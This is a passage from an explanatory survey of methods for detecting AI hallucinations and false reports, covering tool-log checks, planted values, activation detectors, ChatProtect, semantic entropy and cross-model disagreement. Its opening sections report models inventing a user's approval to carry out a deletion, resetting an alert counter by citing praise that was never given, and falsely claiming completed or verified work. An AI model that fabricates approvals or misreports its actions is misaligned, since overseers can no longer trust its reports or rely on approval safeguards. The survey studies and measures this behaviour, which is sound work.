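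Models also invent actions by other people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives two examples from internal use. In one, the system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model quoted an approval that the user had never written. In the other, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the counter, claiming that a user had told it "well done Claude!" Such cases were very rare, but a list of phrases beginning with "I" would miss both. Claims like these need to be checked against the user's messages, and a plain text search for the quotation would have exposed the first invention.

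### What developers have measured

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports results from tests in which the prompt requires a tool that the model doesn't have. Opus 4.5 avoided hallucinating in 35.1% of these cases, the later Opus 4.6 in only 26.0%, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Mythos Preview typically did this by stating that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative.

The rates are much lower for ordinary tasks. While training its models, Anthropic used a classifier to flag episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On the same set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Training tasks also differ from what users ask for.

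Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one model created difficult situations and another scored the behaviour. One score covers false claims that a task is complete, successful or verified, and another covers misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did better than previous Claude models on both. The scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often these behaviours occur. The judge, Mythos 5, is closely related to Mythos 5.1 and may have missed some of the same things.

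OpenAI ran two comparable tests on GPT-6 Astra. The first uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements in the final response, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made such statements four times as often as Astra. The second test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but without a working search tool. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products. The ratios are therefore better evidence of progress between the two models than of what users experience.

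The trend since then is less clear. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. Deception, however, covers much more than invented tool use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures, but cautions that the headline omits what the model was compared with.

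The four-step check can also miss a failure that the answer leaves out, because an omission isn't a false action claim. For example, the answer might not mention that three tests failed. To catch this, a checker has to start from the failed calls in the log and look for each one in the answer.

Because invented actions are this rare, precision again depends mostly on the false positive rate. If 0.2% of final reports contain an invented action, a check with 80% recall that also flags 1% of the reports without one has a precision of 14%. Most developers would therefore benefit more from reducing false positives, by excluding figurative verbs and finding the previous day's log, than from raising recall.

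### Planted values

A tester who can't see the log can plant a value that the model can learn only by using the tool. For example, the tester writes a random six-digit build code into a file and asks the model to read the file and report the code. A model that never opened the file has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. If the model says "I read the file" but gives a different number, it either didn't read the file or misreported the code.

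A value planted in a file to test whether the model read it must be new for each run and absent from the prompt, the file name and all earlier results. A correct answer proves little about whether the model read the rest of the file, because it could read the first few lines and invent the others. Planting several values, including one near the end, checks more of the file.

A variant replaces a familiar fact with a false one. If a test database gives a fictional number of employees for a well-known company and the model reports the real number, it probably answered from its training data. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, the search tool is missing, so any search result in the answer is invented.

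Planted values don't work for actions that change something but return little, such as sending an email. For these actions, the tester should check for the effect, such as a message in the recipient's inbox. The method also uses prepared tasks, so a pass suggests that the system is less likely to invent tool use in general, but it doesn't verify any particular answer to a real user.

### Amazon's activation detector

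The log check and planted values both detect errors after the model has responded. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tries to detect them while the model is writing a tool call. It defines five kinds of error: calling a tool that doesn't exist, choosing an unsuitable tool, giving an invalid argument, leaving out a required argument, and "tool bypass", in which the model produces the output itself instead of calling the tool. In the o3 conversations, the model bypassed the tool and gave a false account of what it had done. A model that estimates a loan payment without using or mentioning the calculator also bypasses the tool, but its response contains no action phrase for a check to flag.

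The detector uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. It takes them from the last layer at three points in the call: the start of the tool's name, the arguments (whose activations are averaged) and the closing bracket. A small neural network turns them into a probability that the call is wrong. If the probability is above a threshold, the system can block the call, ask the user to confirm it or prompt the model again. The detector adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations.

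To get training examples, the researchers took recorded conversations about health, finance and other calculations and removed the correct tool call from each. They asked the model to supply the missing call and labelled its answer hallucinated if it didn't match the original. This avoids labelling by hand, but it can mislabel a different call that would have worked equally well.

The accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 86.4%. The detailed results are less impressive:

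| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never flagged anything | Precision of flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 86% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 71% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 34% | 62% |

The detector does best on GPT-OSS-20B, where it still misses almost half of the wrong calls. On Qwen-7B, it is less accurate than a detector that never flags anything.

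Healy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which gives the model the same request three times and checks whether the calls agree. Its accuracy was about 94% or 95% for all three models, and nearly all the calls it flagged were wrong. They write that their own detector has higher recall on every model, but their recall figures for it average over correct and wrong calls. The simpler method caught 79% of the wrong calls on GPT-OSS-20B and 73% on Llama-3.1-8B, more than the detector did, but only 45% on Qwen-7B, where the detector caught more. This comparison is rough because the simpler method's figures imply that about 24% of Llama's calls were wrong in its test, compared with 43% in the detector's test.

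The results provide very little evidence about tool bypass, because the researchers scored all five errors together. The detector also takes its activations from three points that exist only if the model writes a call, and the researchers don't explain what it uses when there is no call. Averaging the activations over the whole response would avoid this problem, and on Qwen-7B it worked about as well as the other ways of combining activations that they tried. But a developer who has specified which questions need a tool can find a bypass from the log, without any activations. If a question needs the calculator and the log has no calculator call, the model bypassed it.

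## ChatProtect and contradictions between two sentences

When a model answers from its training alone, there is no tool log to check its claims against. But if two of its statements contradict each other, at least one must be false.

Checking two statements for contradiction only works if both are about the same thing. "The company has 12,460 employees" and "The company has 11,900 employees" contradict each other if both describe the end of 2025, but not if one describes 2024. Agreement doesn't show that the statements are true, since a model can repeat the same error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error.

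### How ChatProtect works

Most facts appear only once in an answer, so there is usually nothing to compare them with. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, get around this by having the model write each sentence a second time. Their tool, ChatProtect, came out of ETH Zurich. One of their examples is a description of William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT:

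1. ChatGPT writes the description, which includes the sentence "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States."
2. A small language model extracts a triple from the sentence, made up of a subject ("He"), a relation ("was born") and an object (the detail of the birth).
3. ChatProtect hides the object. It gives ChatGPT the topic, the text before the sentence and the triple with a blank in it, and asks for a sentence that fills the blank. ChatGPT writes "He was born in 1960."
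4. An analysing model, here ChatGPT again, reads both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other and then answers yes or no. Here it answers yes.
5. The analysing model removes the conflicting detail from the original sentence, leaving "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

Freeman was born in 1957, according to Wikipedia, so both years were wrong. ChatProtect removed the error without finding the right year. It goes through the whole text three times in this way and then deletes any sentence it still flags.

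A contradiction doesn't prove that the sentence in the answer is false, because the error may be in the second sentence, which is generated only for the test. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. If the error in the remaining cases was equally likely to be in either sentence, the original was false in about 82% of all the contradictions. When the original is true, ChatProtect removes a correct detail. For example, the model Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that the series *Black Mirror* started on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. In the second sentence, it wrote that the series started on Netflix, and the revision removed the mention of Channel 4.

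ChatProtect might also catch errors in the invented answer about a company's finances. If the tool results contain no research budget, a model asked to fill in "The company spent _ on research" could easily produce something other than $640 million. But it could also repeat that figure if it came from the model's training data.

### Constraining the second sentence

The prompt for the second sentence has to fix what the sentence is about without fixing what it claims. Mündler and colleagues compared their fill-in-the-blank prompt with three others, using ChatGPT both to write and to analyse:

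| Prompt for the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Write questions about the original and answer them | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 17.7% | 84.2% |

A model that continues the text may write about Freeman's research instead of his birth, in which case the two sentences cannot contradict each other. If the model rephrases the original sentence, it copies the date. With questions, the model determines how tightly the answer is constrained.

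Two different ways of filling in the blank may both be true. For example, "He was a member of _" could be completed with a parliament or a learned society, and someone can belong to both. The analysing model has to recognise that such answers don't contradict each other. Its recall was 83% when it explained before answering, compared with 65% when it had to answer yes or no straight away, and precision was about the same.

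### The 2023 experiment

The researchers had four models write three descriptions each of 30 subjects with Wikipedia articles, from Homer Simpson to the Pattimura Stadium in Indonesia. Two annotators then labelled each sentence pair from these 360 texts. ChatGPT was the analysing model throughout. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions not checkable online | Precision | Recall | F1 |
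|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 78.6% |

All four models are now obsolete, so the first column is only of historical interest, and the method matters more. The recall figures give the share of contradictory pairs that ChatProtect flagged, not the share of false sentences. If a model wrote a false sentence and then repeated the falsehood, the pair counted as consistent, so missing it did not lower ChatProtect's recall.

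The third column gives the best reason to use the method. The annotators searched Wikipedia, including translated articles, and then the wider web. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, they found no text that could resolve them, so a detector that relies on web search would have had no evidence to use either.

Results depended heavily on the analysing model. On ChatGPT's texts, GPT-4 reached a recall of 82%, Llama 2 46% and Vicuna-13B 25%. The weaker analysers were rarely wrong when they flagged a contradiction, but they explained most contradictions away. When one sentence said the musician Diane Arkenstone was born in Nebraska and another said California, Vicuna-13B saw no contradiction, arguing that both are American states and that she might have moved. GPT-4's recall fell to 66% on its own texts, where the researchers found the contradictions more subtle.

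The average ChatGPT description took 259 tokens to write, and checking it with ChatProtect took 79 times as many. ChatProtect calls a model several times for every sentence, and each prompt repeats all the text before that sentence, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the amount of prompt text. At 2023 prices a check cost about four cents, which is affordable for a medical summary but would add up quickly if a busy chat service checked every message.

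Mündler and colleagues also tried 1,500 short factual questions, with and without giving the model retrieved text. Retrieval reduced the share of answers that ChatProtect flagged from 18.2% to 12.7% for ChatGPT and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama 2. Between 74% and 84% of the flags were correct. Excluding the wrong flags, about 11% of ChatGPT's answers and 16% of Llama 2's still led to a contradiction with retrieval, often because the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the fact in question. Annotators checked only flagged pairs here, so recall is unknown.

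ChatProtect also beat three versions of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares a sentence with many resampled ones. Its lead was largest at spotting contradictions in sentence pairs, the task it was built for, but it also did better at spotting false sentences when both methods had 20 samples. The three SelfCheckGPT versions used word probabilities, text similarity and automatically generated quiz questions instead of a large model as the judge, so some of ChatProtect's lead probably came from using ChatGPT in that role.

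### Searching one finished answer

ChatProtect only compares two versions of the same sentence, so it doesn't look for conflicts between, say, the second and ninth paragraphs of an answer. Searching a finished text for these conflicts requires no new sentences from the model, and the reader can see both sides of any conflict. But this search can only catch errors that conflict with something else in the text. The description of Freeman gives his birth year once, so it contains no contradiction to find.

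The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A text of *n* sentences has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten sentences and 44,850 for 300. To reduce this work, *LegalWiz* (2025), a framework for legal documents, first filters the pairs, then has a small model label each remaining pair as contradictory or not. A large model examines only the pairs that the small one labels contradictory or labels with low confidence.

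But comparing pairs of sentences can't find every contradiction. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines a continuity error in a story as a statement whose opposite follows from everything else in the story. Deriving that opposite may take more than one other sentence. If a report says that a trial had 40 patients, that 25 recovered and that 20 did not, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot.

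Long stories offer some evidence on how often models contradict themselves within a text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, extracts passages that are likely to conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for each error. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and LongAlign-13B, a small model from 2024, had 3.7. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length.

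Even the highest of these rates is far below the rate ChatProtect found, which was roughly one contradiction in every five or six sentences. Fiction and encyclopaedic text aren't directly comparable, and the models are from different years. A model writing a story can also read what it has already written, whereas ChatProtect deliberately hides the detail. The true rates in stories are probably higher than measured, since o4-mini must have missed some errors.

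### The tenfold rule

The check on a finished answer that takes the least computation uses only the answer's numbers. AI.Sentinel, the software library with the detectors for stale knowledge and unsourced statistics, has a rule that flags values that differ by more than a factor of ten. The developers rate such a mismatch as suspicious but warn in *Hallucination detectors (9)* that it is sometimes legitimate because of units or magnitudes. They don't explain how the rule chooses which values to compare, although that choice is most of the difficulty.

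The invented answer about the company contains seven numbers: 9.3%, $4.81 billion, 2025, 18.1%, 2024, 12,500 and $640 million. If the rule compared every number with every other, it would check 21 pairs and raise an alarm for the 16 that differ by more than a factor of ten. All 16 alarms would be false, because the answer doesn't contradict itself.

A usable version has to compare only numbers that describe the same quantity. The following pairs are invented, and the rule compares the bare numbers after converting "million" and "billion":

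| First statement | Second statement | Ratio | Rule | Actual relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $4.81 billion | Revenue was $4.81 million | 1,000 | Flags | Contradiction |
| Revenue was $4.81 billion | Revenue was $4.18 billion | 1.15 | Passes | Contradiction |
| He was born in 1955 | He was born in 1960 | 1.003 | Passes | Contradiction |
| The trial had 1,200 patients | The trial had 120 patients | 10 | Passes | Contradiction |
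| The margin was 18.1% | The margin was 0.181 | 100 | Flags | Same value |
| The route is 5 km long | The route is 5,000 m long | 1,000 | Flags | Same value |
| The company has 12,460 employees | The company has 85 employees in Oslo | 147 | Flags | Different quantities |

The rule does catch one plausible slip, writing "million" for "billion". It is useless for dates, because no two years between 203 and 2026 differ by more than a factor of ten, so it would have missed both of Freeman's wrong birth years. It would also miss any error that replaces one percentage between 10% and 100% with another in that range.

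Lowering the threshold would catch the two revenue figures, but it would also flag any answer that compares this year's revenue with last year's. Even when two numbers describe the same thing, they may not conflict, as "about 12,500 employees" and "12,460 employees" can both be true. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) avoided conflicting numbers in their tests of contradictory tax cases because a reader can take the second number as an update or an approximation.

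### How well current models find contradictions

Most contradictions involve meaning as well as numbers, so finding them takes a language model. In 2025, Sclar and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested performed close to chance at detecting continuity errors in stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still miss many such errors.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on ContraDoc, a set of 891 news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories. Its creators had added a contradiction to 449 of them. The documents average fewer than 40 sentences, so they are not even very long. GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictory documents and flagged 13% of the others. Recall varied enormously with the type of contradiction:

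| Contradiction | Share that GPT-6 Sol found |
|---|---|
| Added as a new sentence | 93% |
| Made by replacing a sentence | 53% |
| Negation or number | 90% |
| Other facts or content | 71% |
| Perspective or emotion | 40% |

The first two rows probably differ because an added sentence can appear alongside the statement it contradicts, while replacing a sentence may remove the most obvious conflicting statement, in which case the model has to detect the contradiction from the rest of the text.

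About half the documents in ContraDoc have an added contradiction, so precision is higher there than it would be where contradictions are rarer. If 5% of documents contained a contradiction, only 22% of GPT-6 Sol's flags would be correct. A model from Perplexity that outputs only a verdict and a probability missed more contradictions (45%) but falsely flagged only 5% of the other documents. At the same 5% rate of contradictions, its precision would be 37%, and it costs less than 1% as much to run. Some of these false alarms may be correct flags, though, because documents without an added contradiction could still contain one.

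A yes-or-no verdict on a whole document also leaves the reader to find the conflict. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score the sentences that a model gives as evidence. Their method deletes those sentences, asks the model to search the rest, and repeats until the model finds nothing more. It then asks the model which of the collected sentences actually conflict. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this method extracted better evidence than a single request, but was not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction.

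Contradictions are even harder to detect in full research papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator identified 13 contradictions in papers on microbes and cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were the only models to find any of them, and they found one. GPT-5 also found five that the human had missed, but it invented or misread two others. These numbers are small and the models are from 2025, but people and models seem to overlook different contradictions, so a human list isn't a reliable answer key.

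The wording of the request may matter as much as the choice of model. Sadowski and Chudziak added a contradiction to tax cases, such as one sentence stating that a couple files jointly and another that they file separately. They asked six models to calculate the tax, or return nothing if the facts didn't determine it. The four models that did well on ordinary cases returned nothing for at most 15% of the contradictory ones. For 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they gave the answer to the original case, as if the added sentence weren't there. When asked only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. None of the six models wrongly reported a contradiction in more than 5.5% of the unaltered cases.

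Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, found something similar in open-weight models. The models had to follow a chain of if-then rules in which one premise contradicted an intermediate step. The right answer was "Indeterminate", and models without special training in reasoning almost never gave it. The prompt didn't tell them to use that answer for conflicting premises, so they may have detected more conflicts than their scores suggest. Either way, a developer shouldn't count on a model to flag a contradiction during another task. A separate request to look for contradictions takes one more call.

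Conversations add a further difficulty because a model may be right to contradict itself. If a user points out a mistake and the model corrects it, the new statement contradicts the old one but should not be flagged. AI.Sentinel has a detector for contradictions within a conversation, and its documentation calls them "unambiguous", but corrections are an exception. Other contradictions are hard to detect. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with known flaws, has the assistant call something the "primary factor" in one turn and "one of several factors" in a later one. No number changes and neither statement negates the other, so a rule that compares values or looks for "not" would miss the contradiction.

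## Comparing many answers to the same question

ChatProtect checks each sentence against one alternative version, so a single unrepresentative sample can determine the result. Other methods sample ten or twenty answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. This works well when a model's errors vary between samples, but if the model makes the same error every time, more samples only make the wrong answer look more certain.

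### SelfCheckGPT

Because the software picks each token partly at random, two runs of the same prompt can differ. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that facts a model has learned will recur in most runs, while invented details will change. Their method generates 20 more passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original by how poorly the new passages support it. They tried five ways of scoring:

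- **Text similarity:** find the most similar sentence in each sample and average the similarities.
- **Quiz:** write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and check whether the samples lead to the same answers as the original.
- **Rarest word:** count how often each word of the sentence occurs across all the passages, and score the sentence by its rarest word.
- **Contradiction classifier:** have a small trained model estimate how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence.
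- **Yes-or-no question:** ask a large model whether each sample supports the sentence, count 0 for yes and 1 for no, and take the average.

If 3 of the 20 samples support a birth date, for example, the yes-or-no score is 17/20, or 0.85.

The test data were 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely invented. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of the flags as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The harder task leaves out passages that were invented from start to finish and counts only entirely invented sentences.

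| Method | All false sentences | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Text similarity | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| Quiz | 84.3 | 40.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Contradiction classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Yes-or-no question | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Yes-or-no question, with Wikipedia text instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 |

These results come from GPT-3, which is now obsolete, and the test set inflates every score in the first column because 73% of its sentences are false. Still, the last row shows that on the harder task, one paragraph of real evidence helped more than 20 samples from the model.

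### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the original sentence, whereas semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ in meaning from one another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it to find confabulations, their term for wrong claims that change for arbitrary reasons. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

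The method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as one answer.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is a group's share of the answers.

The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version counts answers instead, so it doesn't need access to those probabilities, and it performs about as well.

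Suppose ten answers to "When was the company founded?" split into six for 1998, three for 1999 and one for 2001. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Ten different answers would give a score of ln 10, or 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0, even if they were all wrong. The score doesn't depend on which group of answers is right, so it is 0.90 whether the company was founded in 2001 or 1987.

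Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations.

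The researchers made the models answer from memory because the models made too few errors to study when given the source passages. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems that answer from tool results.

Longer texts need an extra step, because regenerating a paragraph may produce different facts in a different order. The researchers had a model split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and write six questions for each claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. Averaging the entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly. Most of the method's errors came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

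### Grouping numbers

Answers that contain numbers are easy to group wrongly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

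For the biographies, the researchers loosened the rule so that two answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This fixes the example, but now "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other. So the order of the samples can change the score if a program compares each new answer only with the first one in a group.

A program can avoid some of this with numerical answers by converting units and then rounding before it groups them. In an invented example, ten answers to a question about revenue consist of four that read "$4.81 billion", two "4,812 million dollars", two "$4.8 billion", one "$4.18 billion" and one "$4.81 million". The entropy is 1.47 when the answers are grouped by wording. After conversion to dollars and rounding to two significant figures, the first eight fall into one group and the entropy drops to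 0.64. The two wrong answers remain separate.

Rounding has its own edge cases. For example, 4.849 and 4.851 are nearly equal but round to 4.8 and 4.9. To mark answers right or wrong, Tan and colleagues gave their grader a rule that sets the precision by the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120,000, then 115,000 and 124,000 are correct but 113,000 is not. A sampling method has no reference answer, so its designer has to decide how precise the answer needs to be.

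### When every sample repeats the error

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan and colleagues, defines an error as self-consistent if 15 new samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

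They then tested detectors separately on the two types of error, using four models and two sets of questions. The ranges show the lowest and highest AUROC. The two classifiers in the last rows were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to real use. These classifiers mostly scored higher when tested on the set they were trained on.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
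|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The semantic entropy result for self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, so correct answers can only score the same or look more suspect. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't depend on agreement between samples and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

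An overall AUROC hides this weakness when self-consistent errors are rare. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The combined figure would be about 0.84 if 10% of all errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if 50% were. If better models mainly make fewer inconsistent errors, semantic entropy becomes worse at detecting the errors that remain.

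Training models to reason may have the same effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites an audit by Ding (2026) that used GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure is rough, because the data came from students' separate runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Anyone sampling multiple-choice answers should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

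A model can even be consistently wrong on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated runs. They then put a harmless introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Of the answers that became wrong, between 10% and 40% had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This was true whether they measured certainty by token probabilities or by semantic entropy. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, but the effect was no weaker in the largest.

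These errors also recurred across introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of errors made with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, overlapped by 17% between two different introductions, compared with 3% for random sets of errors. Sampling the same prompt again won't reveal such an error, but sampling without the introduction might, since the model gets the plain question right. Varying the wording between samples is therefore a sensible precaution, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their method.

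In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the question. They asked a model to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, possibly because it links Warner Bros. more strongly with him. Their detector removes the keyword that most affects the choice and asks again. The model often switches to the right answer if its first was wrong, and tends to become undecided if its first was right. On questions about scientists where the model knew the answers, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.91, but it needs two candidate answers to compare.

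### Asking a second model

A different model may not share the error. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. The last row of their results above shows the improvement. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, and a large one from a different family helped most. The method needs labelled training examples and access to a second model's activations.

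*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids the training. A program computes how improbable the answer's tokens are under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this beat the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models. It may work less well on prose. Manakul and colleagues similarly scored GPT-3's passages with LLaMA's average token probabilities, and the result was barely better than guessing. They suspected that one model can assign low probability to another's ordinary wording, a problem that hardly arises when the answer is a single option.

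*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines the variation among one model's answers with the differences between models and gets better results than from the variation alone. The benefit shrinks if the models have similar training data or the same biases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to make the same errors if they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are both accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, although the difference was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. The sample is small, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the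 answer key. On one question, every model chose D, while the listed answer was B.

The strongest overlap appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% for Qwen and Llama, because it covers only models that failed on the question, whereas the 9.6% also counts the questions that Llama got right. If a second model failed on 20% of the first model's errors and matched its wrong option in 87% of those cases, disagreement would expose 83% of the first model's errors. If it failed on 80% of them, disagreement would expose only 30%. A second model therefore helps most if it is good at the questions the first one gets wrong.

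The same study found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote is a poor way to choose the answer here, but disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. It also causes false alarms, because a weak second model will disagree with many right answers.

### Uncertainty about the question or about the answer

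Tao and colleagues left sampling methods out of their 80-model study of hedges, partly because these methods require more computation. They also objected that such methods measure uncertainty about the question rather than about the answer the model gave. In the example with an entropy of 0.90, a user who received "1998" and one who received "2001" would see the same score, even though six samples support the first answer and only one supports the second.

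The objection applies to basic semantic entropy but much less to SelfCheckGPT, which scores the original sentence against the samples. A designer can also report the share of samples that agree with the answer given, which here is 60% or 10%.

The distinction matters most for slips. Suppose a tool returns revenue of $4.81 billion and the model writes $4.18 billion. Ten new answers based on the same tool result might all say $4.81 billion, so their entropy would be zero and the wrong answer would pass. Comparing the original answer with either the samples or the tool result would catch the slip, but using the tool result takes no further model calls.

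### MARCH

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, have the model answer again from documents instead of from memory. Their system, developed mainly at Alibaba, has three roles:

1. The Solver answers the user's question from retrieved documents.
2. The Proposer reads the answer and turns each important number into a question to which that number is the exact answer.
3. The Checker receives these questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or its numbers. It must give its evidence and reply with a number or "Cannot answer".

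A program then compares the numbers. The Checker doesn't see the original answer because a judge that reads a fluent answer next to the documents may accept it uncritically. But one model plays all three roles, so it can still misread the same table twice.

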